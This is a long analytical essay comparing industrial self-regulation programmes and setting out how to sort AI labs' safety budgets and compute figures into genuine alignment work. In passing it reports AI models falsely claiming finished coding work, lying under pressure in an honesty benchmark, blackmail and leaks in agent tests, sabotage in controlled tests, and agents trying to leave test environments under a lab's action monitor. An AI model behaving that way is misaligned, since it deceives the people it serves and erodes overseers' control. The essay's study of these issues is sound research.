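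A programme like this can attract the companies most likely to have accidents. As an invented example, suppose membership would save a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business after an accident, because the company could show that it had followed accepted practice. Membership is then worth an average of $100,000 a year to a clean company with a 1% annual chance of an accident, and $500,000 to a dirty one with a 5% chance. If membership costs $300,000 a year, only the dirty company joins. Outsiders then put less pressure on it, and it may make even less effort. But if inspectors required it to spend $2 million a year on cleaner equipment, it would have to become cleaner or stay out.

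King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the real programme had these problems. They used the reports on listed toxic chemicals that American plants must send the government each year, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below what was normal for its size and line of business.

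In 1990 the members were dirtier than comparable companies and tended to operate in the dirtier parts of the industry. They also improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members increased the rate at which they cut their emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, and members by less than 2.

The evidence that the programme made its members worse is weaker than these figures suggest. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, members' slower improvement relative to the industry was no longer statistically significant. They are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. They also didn't find that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean ones left in large numbers. Most of the 1990 members had presumably belonged to the association before the programme existed, so their dirtiness doesn't show that the programme attracted them. Members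 may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

Even so, the comparison with non-members was essential, because the whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could have published its own falling emissions and credited Responsible Care without saying anything false. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a security programme with outside verification. It also cited praise from a world summit in Johannesburg. Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

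The programme's record was better on accidents than on pollution, at least early on. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes earlier research which found that membership reduced workplace accidents between 1988 and 2001, although other research found that the programme increased pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours, so a company that cares only about itself has more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes. The benefit may not have lasted. For 1995 to 2010, the paper found no significant reduction in accidents from membership, either because the programme had stopped working or because the rest of the industry had caught up.

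### What outside certification changed

Critics of Responsible Care had long complained that outsiders couldn't check it. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but the reviewers didn't audit the plants or look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

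The association approved a stronger check in 2002. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor, the first by the end of 2007, and renew it every three years. Critics had wanted this kind of reform, and it allowed researchers to compare members with non-members before and after the change.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible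 Care achieve its promise. If the promise was cleaner and safer plants, the results of the two studies make that credit hard to accept.

A null result doesn't prove that certification did nothing. Some plants may have improved while others got worse, or the effect may have been too small to detect. But there is reason to expect little effect, because the auditors certified management practices, and a plant can have an excellent procedure for reviewing its emissions and still emit as much as before. For accidents, Li and colleagues (2014) suggest that certification may also have made little difference because following the safety requirements is in every plant's own interest, so members were willing to do it even without an auditor.

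### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another's plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended this. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, another presidential commission considered a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

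INPO assesses plants against its own performance standards, using inspection teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to numerical grades, the direct involvement of chief executives and the effect on insurance rates. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, a plant's grade affects its insurance premium and coverage. After a bad inspection, INPO can take its complaints as far as the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

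Insurance has unusual force in the American nuclear industry because utilities have almost no choice of insurer. One company, NEIL, covers essentially all their property, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, had made the plants insure one another, so even the best plant could be billed for an accident at the worst. Devanney is a fierce critic of the government's nuclear inspectors, which is a reason to discount his comparisons between them and INPO somewhat. But his point about shared losses fits the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The report attributes the utilities' commitment to INPO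 to their recognition that the actions of any one of them affect all the rest.

The regulator also gave INPO's criticisms more weight. King and Lenox mention two occasions when INPO chose to share its assessment of a plant with the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection. In one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, judged it highly successful, and called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

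The usual measure of whether the plants got safer is the capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. According to the CSIS slides, a typical American plant managed 63% in the 1980s, and INPO and self-regulation have brought significant improvement since. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade body, NEI, describes 20 years of improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability.

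It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. An idle reactor earns nothing, so its owner has a commercial reason to raise the capacity factor even if nobody inspects the plant. NEI credits the utilities, the regulator, INPO and a new approach to regulation that concentrates on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Practically every operator belongs to INPO, which prevents bad operators from staying outside. But it also means researchers can't judge how well the programme works by comparing members with non-members, the comparison that exposed Responsible Care.

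Official reports don't settle the matter, because INPO helps write some of them. For example, it prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with the NRC. The case for INPO rests mainly on Rees's detailed study and a plausible mechanism, and is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

### Which features went with real improvement

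| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care from 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself, with reviews by other companies from 1996 | Independent auditors | INPO's teams, with staff from other utilities |
| What they check | Progress in adopting the codes | Management practices | How the plant operates, with a numerical grade |
| Cost of failing | Gentle pressure from other members | No certificate, which members must have | Dearer insurance, pressure on the board, possible shutdown |
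| Losses members share | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation and money |
| Measured result | No faster cuts in emissions than non-members; fewer accidents at first | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents | Better plant performance, but no comparison group |

INPO and Responsible Care differ in too many ways for two cases to show which feature mattered most. The 2005 reform is more informative because it mainly changed one thing, replacing weak checks on members with independent ones. The programme was still about management practices, and researchers could detect no improvement. Inspection alone evidently isn't enough. It probably has to cover what the plant actually does, and a bad result has to have consequences for the company.

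King similarly writes in the Tuck article that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial evaluation, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He and Lenox suggested in their paper that sanctions should come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association faces legal and practical difficulties in punishing its own members.

Shared losses create a more ambiguous incentive. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. Each company then has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but also a temptation to leave the expense to them. INPO's grades counter that temptation because a plant with a poor grade pays more for its own insurance.

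What the companies share also matters. Chemical companies shared a reputation, which, as King and Lenox observe, a trade association can protect by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities shared a reputation too, but they also shared the bill for a meltdown, which advertising could not have reduced.

INPO's reports are confidential, so the public learns little about which plants did well. Openness can therefore be a poor guide to how serious safety work is. Someone who read only the two programmes' brochures could easily have preferred Responsible Care, which published its principles. It would have been better to ask what happened to the last member that failed. In the late 1990s, the chemical association had expelled nobody and had recently begun to offer help to companies that were slow to adopt the codes, while INPO could point to a reactor that had been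 closed.

### Where AI differs

The most capable AI models come from a handful of labs, fewer than INPO's 27 member utilities, which should make an agreement easier to reach and police. But nuclear utilities barely competed with one another, partly because of regulation, so one could lend its best engineers to inspect another's reactor. A lab that let a rival's engineers examine its training methods would reveal its most valuable secrets. Competition also weakens the shared interest in safety, because one lab's accident may frighten its customers into moving to another lab, which then profits. Antitrust law would be a problem for labs too, because it often restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

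Insurance can't easily take the place of a regulator either. Anthropic has warned that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and insurers can't raise a lab's premiums for a risk they don't cover.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of performance. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report the weight of each chemical they emitted. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI researchers have benchmarks, but Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, points out that these simplify the world and that a released model will be used in situations nobody simulated. She also cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark instead of the version it released. If a benchmark score determined a lab's insurance premium, every lab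 would have a reason to submit a specially tuned version too.

INPO relies heavily on the judgement of experienced people who visit plants, so a similar body for AI could start work before anyone had invented a good benchmark. Its inspectors would have less evidence to guide them, though. Nuclear engineers knew what a meltdown was and had just seen a partial one. The worst harms that people fear from AI haven't happened, so nobody has a record of the warning signs that precede them.

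The early record of Responsible Care may be the best guide to what labs would do under a voluntary programme without inspectors or penalties. Chemical companies seem to have reduced the accidents that damaged their own plants, but did no better than anyone else on the pollution that mostly harmed other people. Labs might likewise stop their models from deleting customers' files or breaking into other companies' computers, because those failures quickly cost them business. They might do much less about dangers that are years away.

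## Sorting a safety budget line by line

If labs mostly fix the failures that cost them business, a detailed safety budget should show it. The total won't, because a billion dollars of safety spending can contain very little alignment work. An outsider has to take the budget one line at a time, and can do most of the sorting with four questions:

1. What does the money change in the model, or in what anyone knows about the model? If the answer is nothing, the line isn't alignment work, however useful it may be.
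2. Does the work also make the model able to do more? If so, it is joint spending, and someone has to choose how much of it to count.
3. Would customers or the law have forced the lab to do it anyway? Whatever they would have forced isn't additional.
4. Can the results stop or change a release? If the lab would release the model whatever a test showed, it is paying for information at best, and perhaps only for a press release.

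Suppose a lab pays $5 million for a team to look for cases where its coding model claims to have finished a job that it hasn't. This is alignment work because it tests whether the model acts as intended, and it does little to improve the model's coding skill. Customers would eventually have complained about the false claims, so the lab would perhaps have spent $4 million of this anyway. If the lab then retrained the model and released it three weeks late, the work clearly had an effect.

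A lab can support its answers with ordinary documents, such as a change to its training instructions, test scores from before and after, or a clause in a contract. For a safety test, the best document is a pass mark that staff wrote down before running the test, because once the results are in, someone can nearly always find a reason to accept them.

Some good work will fail the question about releases. Research on models that don't exist yet can't delay this year's product, but it may still be the most important item in the budget. A lab should get less leeway if it describes a budget line as testing but can't name anything that a bad result would change.

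### The hard lines

Training on human preferences changes the model, but it also makes the product easier to sell. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that the technique began as a safety method and that its largest benefit to a company is a more helpful model. Few customers would pay for a chatbot without it, so a lab that cared nothing about safety would still spend most of this money. The best evidence for how to divide this budget line is the lab's instructions to its raters. Rewarding the clearer of two summaries is product work, while rewarding a model for admitting that it broke something is alignment work. The lab should know how many comparisons of each kind it bought.

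The same line may include research that no customer is waiting for, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges. Debate might let people supervise answers they couldn't check alone. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that were ready to use, because the benefits come sooner and are more certain. Money for debate is therefore more likely to be additional than money for another million ratings.

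A misuse filter is usually a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the model explains how to make a nerve agent once the lab switches the filter off, the filter hasn't changed the model. Someone could still call the filter alignment work, because customers use it together with the model and the combination behaves as the lab intends. It helps to classify a filter by whom it guards against, so that stopping a malicious customer counts as misuse prevention and stopping the model from deleting a database when nobody asked it to counts as alignment work.

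Labs also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model, but a model can look safe by refusing nearly everything. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of needless refusal. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar weakness in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models they scored. A lab that reports such a result should also report how often its model gets harmless cases right.

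Security mostly protects the lab's property. Locks, staff checks and encryption keep thieves from copying a model that was expensive to train, and any company with such an asset would pay for them. They also protect the public, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but they don't make the model more likely to act as its developers intend. Security is harder to classify when it is meant to keep the model from getting out. After the break-ins of 2026, a lab might build stronger test environments and record every attempt a model makes to leave them. Those records show whether the model acts as intended, so the cost of keeping and studying them is alignment spending.

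Delaney and colleagues distinguish tests for dangerous abilities, which measure what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which examine whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A model may be able to design a pathogen but never offer to. Only alignment evaluations fit the definition of alignment work, but a test for dangerous abilities can still be one of the most valuable things a lab pays for, as long as a bad result has consequences.

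Testers give a model tools and extra training on the task to see how far it could get, and the lab may learn from this how to build a better product. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models, so labs would have to pay for some of this testing anyway. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have a reason to write tests that are easy to pass, as do outside testers who hope for more work. It helps to ask who set the pass mark and what happened to the last model that missed it.

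Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Researchers try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that a person can follow. They have found patterns in a language model that correspond to ideas such as deception and unsafe code, and have changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Customers rarely notice this work, though it can impress technical recruits. Delaney and colleagues think it could also help companies design more useful models, but only indirectly and at some unknown time. It therefore counts as alignment work and is probably largely additional, but its results seldom affect a release.

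Labs rarely need to make outside grants for legal or commercial reasons. Whether the grants are alignment work depends on what the recipient does with the money, so the lab's accounts alone aren't enough to sort this line. A grant for finding flaws in the lab's models is worth more if the recipient can publish without permission. Some grants are free use of the lab's models, which the lab may value at the price a customer would pay. If free use valued at $10 million costs the lab $3 million to provide, the lab has spent $3 million.

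Public safety reports are easy to count twice because the tests they describe already have their own budget line. The remaining cost is for writing, design and publicity, most of which is communications or legal compliance. A report with enough detail for outsiders to repeat a test also lets them find mistakes in what the lab believes about its model, while a report with no methods affects only what people think of the lab.

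### Separating safety from capability

The question about capability is often the hardest to answer, because more capable models do better on many tests described as safety tests. In 2024 Ren and colleagues measured this overlap by checking how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of models matched their ranking by general capability. They reversed the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

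A rank correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative figure means more capable models tend to score as less safe. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams that measure much the same thing.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
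|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| ANLI | The model copes with reading questions written to trick it | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | The model resists prompts that people wrote to get round its rules | −31.4% |
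| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | The model lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Safety scores also correlated with training compute, which Ren and colleagues could find or estimate for 21 of their 26 chat models. More capable models did better on tests of ethical knowledge but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

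Whether a calibration score mostly reflects accuracy can depend on the formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the difference is due entirely to accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on a general-knowledge test correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

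Ren and colleagues name public relations as one of three sources of safetywashing, along with the habit of calling anything from a safety team "safety" and the temptation to please grantmakers. Their example of a misused benchmark is BBQ, which tests for social bias. One part of BBQ supplies all the facts needed to answer and so tests ordinary comprehension. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety measure.

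Low scores on the bias benchmark BBQ can still reflect poor reasoning rather than bias, as they could with the models of 2024. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely associated with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

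Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that Ren and colleagues posted online, raised the good objection that the newest models tend to be the most capable and have also had the most safety training. A correlation between capability and safety scores might therefore reflect years of successful safety work. A lab could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point. This seems right. A high correlation shows that a better safety score is poor evidence of alignment work, but it doesn't show that the lab wasted its money.

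Later tests mostly support the warning. Desai and colleagues analysed 48 benchmarks after dropping those with saturated scores or formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly associated with capability benchmarks than with others of the same kind, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. Some of the similarity between benchmarks came from how researchers scored them, particularly when another language model did the grading. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks may just mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things.

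The results differ for agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. Wang and colleagues found that general knowledge correlated at 60% with success on customer-service tasks, but at −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. These figures come from about 20 models. The second correlation weakened to −16% when the researchers expanded the group to 40, so it isn't safe to conclude that more capable models behave worse. Still, it seems that capability scores can't be used to measure this kind of safety.

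Researchers can also design a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false answer, then asked neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the models believed. They counted the first answer as a lie only if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, a gap that is probably due more to how the labs trained them than to their size.

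*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also reports that larger models were usually more accurate but not consistently more honest. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 was the strongest on facts but had the lowest honesty score. Improving an honesty score like this is better evidence of alignment work than improving a TruthfulQA result.

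The most useful evidence would come from a lab training a model from the same starting point with and without the safety work, and publishing the safety and capability scores of both versions. If the safety work raises honesty by ten points and capability stays level, the money bought alignment. If both rise, the budget line is joint spending. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have gradually stopped using such controls before, because they felt pressure to raise a popular score by any means.

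### What labs have little reason to fund

Delaney and colleagues studied the question about customers and the law by looking at companies' incentives. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. They then asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

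Two approaches accounted for 50 of the 80 papers: 31 on improving human feedback and 19 on interpretability. Another ten were about making models reliable in unusual or hostile conditions, and nine were about safety evaluations. The researchers identified three areas where the companies published little and had no strong reason to do more:

- **Model organisms** are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it, much as biologists study mice. There was one paper. The work could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that knew about a fault might look negligent in court.
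- **Multi-agent safety** deals with harm that arises when several AI systems interact. There were no papers in the sample. If two companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear which company to blame, so neither has a strong reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design** looks for ways of building AI that are safer from the start, for example with mathematical proofs that the risk stays below some level. There were two papers. The work is slow, and the first systems it produced might be less capable than ordinary ones.

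These counts are a rough guide to spending, because a paper that took three years and a lot of compute counts the same as one that took a summer. The sample leaves out work the companies didn't publish, and the search missed relevant work by DeepMind on interactions between systems. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect the interests of its founders and staff more than any incentive that all companies share.

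Delaney and colleagues' argument about reputation is also open to doubt. They thought publicity about deliberately misaligned models could backfire, but Anthropic's reports of sabotage in controlled tests suggest that frightening results can make a lab look honest. Delaney and colleagues did allow that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered such models, might keep working on them whatever the incentives.

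A budget line in one of these areas is more likely to be additional than a line for preference training, but it isn't necessarily better. Delaney and colleagues chose not to judge how promising each approach was, and a lab can waste money on an unfashionable project as easily as on a popular one.

### One budget and four totals

An allocation rule turns the answers into a total. Suppose a lab announces a safety budget of $1,000 million. The table shows how much of each line counts as alignment work under four rules, in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

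| Line | Budget | All joint spending counts | Half of preference training counts | No preference training counts | Only additional spending counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Preference training | 300 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| Misuse filters | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Required tests | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy and communications | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
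| Outside grants | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **490** | **340** | **190** | **170** |

The totals depend on the assumptions that the filters guard only against malicious users, the security guards only against thieves, the required tests measure only dangerous abilities, and all the grants go to alignment research that the lab had no commercial reason to fund. The last column also depends on the assumption that customers' demands would have led the lab to do $50 million of the alignment research and $270 million of the preference training anyway.

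The highest total is nearly three times the lowest, although the lab has done the same work. The assumptions can matter as much as the rule. Treating the model and its filters as one system would add $200 million to each of the first three totals, and each would rise by $25 million if a quarter of the required tests checked for sabotage instead of dangerous abilities.

The last two totals are close by coincidence. The $190 million total includes research that customers would have paid for and excludes all preference training. The $170 million total excludes that research but includes $30 million of preference training, perhaps for extra raters who look for rare and dangerous behaviour that few customers would notice.

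Each rule gives a lab a different way to improve its figure:

- **Counting all joint spending** rewards relabelling. If the lab merges preference training with a $700 million training run that mostly teaches the model to write software, its alignment total rises from $490 million to $1,190 million.
- **Splitting the line in half** rewards the same trick at half the rate. The fraction is also arbitrary, and a lab can argue for 70% as easily as for 50%. Counting what the raters rewarded would give it some basis, though the lab could then buy a great many cheap safety comparisons.
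- **Excluding preference training** encourages the lab to rename it "alignment research". It also penalises a lab that builds honesty into its main product, and favours one that keeps its alignment researchers in a separate building where they influence nothing.
- **Counting only additional spending** requires a guess about what the lab would otherwise have done, and the lab is the best-informed guesser and the least impartial. It can claim that it would have done almost nothing. If its lobbyists help to defeat a law that would have required a test, it can go on describing the test as voluntary.

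A lab can also change its counting rules from one year to the next. If it excludes preference training one year and counts half of it the next, its alignment spending appears to rise 79%, from $190 million to $340 million, with no new work. A lab would be tempted to do this after a small accident. The same trick works if the lab counts chip-hours instead of dollars, since a training run can still serve two purposes.

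For most purposes it is more honest to report the totals of $190 million and $490 million, because together they show how much depends on the joint line. The $170 million figure instead estimates what the lab gave up for safety, and a lab can give up very little while doing a lot of effective alignment work.

### Does it count if the lab would have done it anyway?

Some people who think about AI safety funding argue that funding commercially useful safety work has almost no additional effect. A lab will pay for a certain amount of safety because customers demand it, and if someone else supplies part of that amount, the lab can cut its own spending. Suppose a lab is willing to spend $100 million to keep its agents out of other companies' computers. If a charity pays for $20 million of the same research, and the lab cuts its own budget to $80 million, the charity has saved the lab money without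 making anyone safer.

Similarly, a lab deserves little credit for an internal safety repair if its sales department would have demanded it a month later. The break-ins of 2026 probably put more safety work in this category, because customers now have an obvious reason to ask whether a lab can contain its agents.

Commercially useful safety work could even do harm. Small, visible failures alarm governments and company boards, which then spend more on safety. Fixing those failures removes the alarm and may leave less visible dangers untouched. This is possible, but it depends on several guesses about how governments would respond to the next accident. The people whose systems AI agents break into would also have good reason to object to leaving a known fault in place.

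Safety work that customers would eventually have forced a lab to do still matters if the lab does it earlier or better. Suppose a flaw has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a serious accident. Customers would have forced the lab to repair it after 12 months, but the lab does so after four. Repairing it eight months earlier reduces the chance of an accident by about 0.8 percentage points. That is much less than the lab might claim, but it isn't negligible. If the lab publishes its method, rivals that adopt it can also repair the flaw sooner.

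Two repairs made at the same time can still differ in quality. Customers who complain that a model hides its mistakes will be satisfied when they stop noticing hidden mistakes. A cheap repair might only teach the model to hide them better, while a more expensive one would involve finding out why it hid them. Revenue from customers may cover the cheap repair but not the extra cost of the more expensive one.

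A lab doesn't always cut its own spending when somebody else does useful research. A new way of detecting deception might make further work cheaper or more promising, so that the lab hires more people to pursue it. The argument that outside research replaces a lab's own spending is strongest when the research directly substitutes for work the lab had planned, and weakest when the lab hadn't thought of the research or didn't know how to do it.

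Labs can also abuse the argument that their spending made a project happen earlier, because nearly any project could have happened later. Comparing the lab with its rivals provides a rough check. If three other labs independently made the same repair within two months, the first lab's lead was probably about two months. If nobody else had made it a year later, the case that the spending had an additional effect is much stronger.

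Additional spending can also understate the effect of acting early. In the invented budget, customers would have forced the lab to do $270 million of preference training anyway. If the lab did all of it a year before it had to, and its cost of capital is 10% a year, the extra cost was about $27 million. For that, the public got an extra year's use of better-behaved models.

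## Reading the figures that labs and outsiders have published

No lab has published a budget as detailed as the invented one. Outsiders have only partial figures: a share of one lab's compute, a count of staff pieced together from the web, a count of research publications, and a few totals for advertising and political donations. Each figure is part of a different total, and people who quote it often leave out that total or replace it with another.

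### Anthropic's 6%

The most informative figure from inside a lab comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026. Soni reports for Reuters that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute during one sample week in July. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work.

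The total covers research and development compute but not the compute used to answer customers' questions. The safety part probably includes more than alignment work, because evaluations usually include tests for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and it calls the figures conservative for that reason. How conservative they are depends on how much of this joint work there was. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, with 6 on safety, 10 on work that serves both equally and 84 on capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the joint work in half gives 11%, and counting all of it as safety gives 16%. If the joint work took only 1 unit, the safety share would be at most 7%.

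The rule may also push the figure up. It decides which category a project belongs to when it could fit either, so a project that mostly serves safety but also helps capability presumably counts entirely as safety. A lab with many such projects would report a higher safety share than if it divided each project proportionally between the two.

The 12% covers AI-driven research, which is part of the research that the 6% covers, so the two figures shouldn't be added or averaged. If AI-driven research used 20% of the research compute, it would account for 2.4 of the 6 percentage points, and safety would take 4.5% of the remaining compute. AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of the total, because 12% of half is already 6%. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that AI agents favor safety projects more than people do. Infobae relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research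 tends to need less compute than training the largest models. If people still direct most of those training runs, leaving them out of the AI-driven total would raise its safety share without anyone doing more safety work.

The same training runs make a single week a poor sample. Suppose a lab's safety teams use a steady 60 units of compute a week. If a big training run raises capability work to 940 units, the safety share that week is 6%. When the run ends and capability work falls to 340 units, the share is 15%. Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly, which should help if it keeps the same rule.

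Anthropic also did the measuring itself. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An evaluator can verify the total by checking how many chips a lab rents and how long they ran. The safety share is much harder to verify, because usage logs don't show whether a job was safety work. Someone still has to read the project's description and decide.

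### How press accounts changed the figure

A Bloomberg story by Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The story presented shares of research compute as shares of all compute, and combined two shares of different totals into one range.

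The word "monitoring" probably comes from another part of the same post, where Anthropic described how it watches its own AI agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. This monitoring may account for some of the 6%, but the figure also covers alignment and interpretability research.

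EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gets the 6% right but says AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all say that 12% of the compute used by AI-driven research went to safety. EconoTimes' version is hard to catch because the number is plausible. Readers who relied on it would take the 12% as a measure of how much compute the agents used and learn nothing about what the agents used it for.

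These errors matter when someone converts the share into dollars. Applying Bloomberg's range to Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 gives $537 million to $1.07 billion, and the upper figure is about three times what the evidence supports.

### From compute to dollars

Wang and Soni reviewed Anthropic's prospectus for Reuters in September, before the public filing, and found that it didn't disclose how much the company was spending on safety research. The company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that the returns on them were unclear.

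An outsider can still put rough limits on the safety compute that the 6% implies. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the public filing of 26 October contains the $8.95 billion total. Two closer estimates are possible from Tom's Hardware's breakdown, which attributes $2.38 billion to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

| Cost to which the 6% applies, first half of 2026 | Amount | Implied safety compute |
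|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $537 million |
| All except serving customers | $6.57 billion | $394 million |
| Only training, research and own use | $5.93 billion | $356 million |

The $537 million is the most this share could imply, because it is calculated as if every chip that served a customer had been doing research. Anthropic could still have spent more than that on safety, since the figure excludes salaries and any joint work that the tie rule assigned to capability. All three rows also depend on one week in July being typical of the six months before it.

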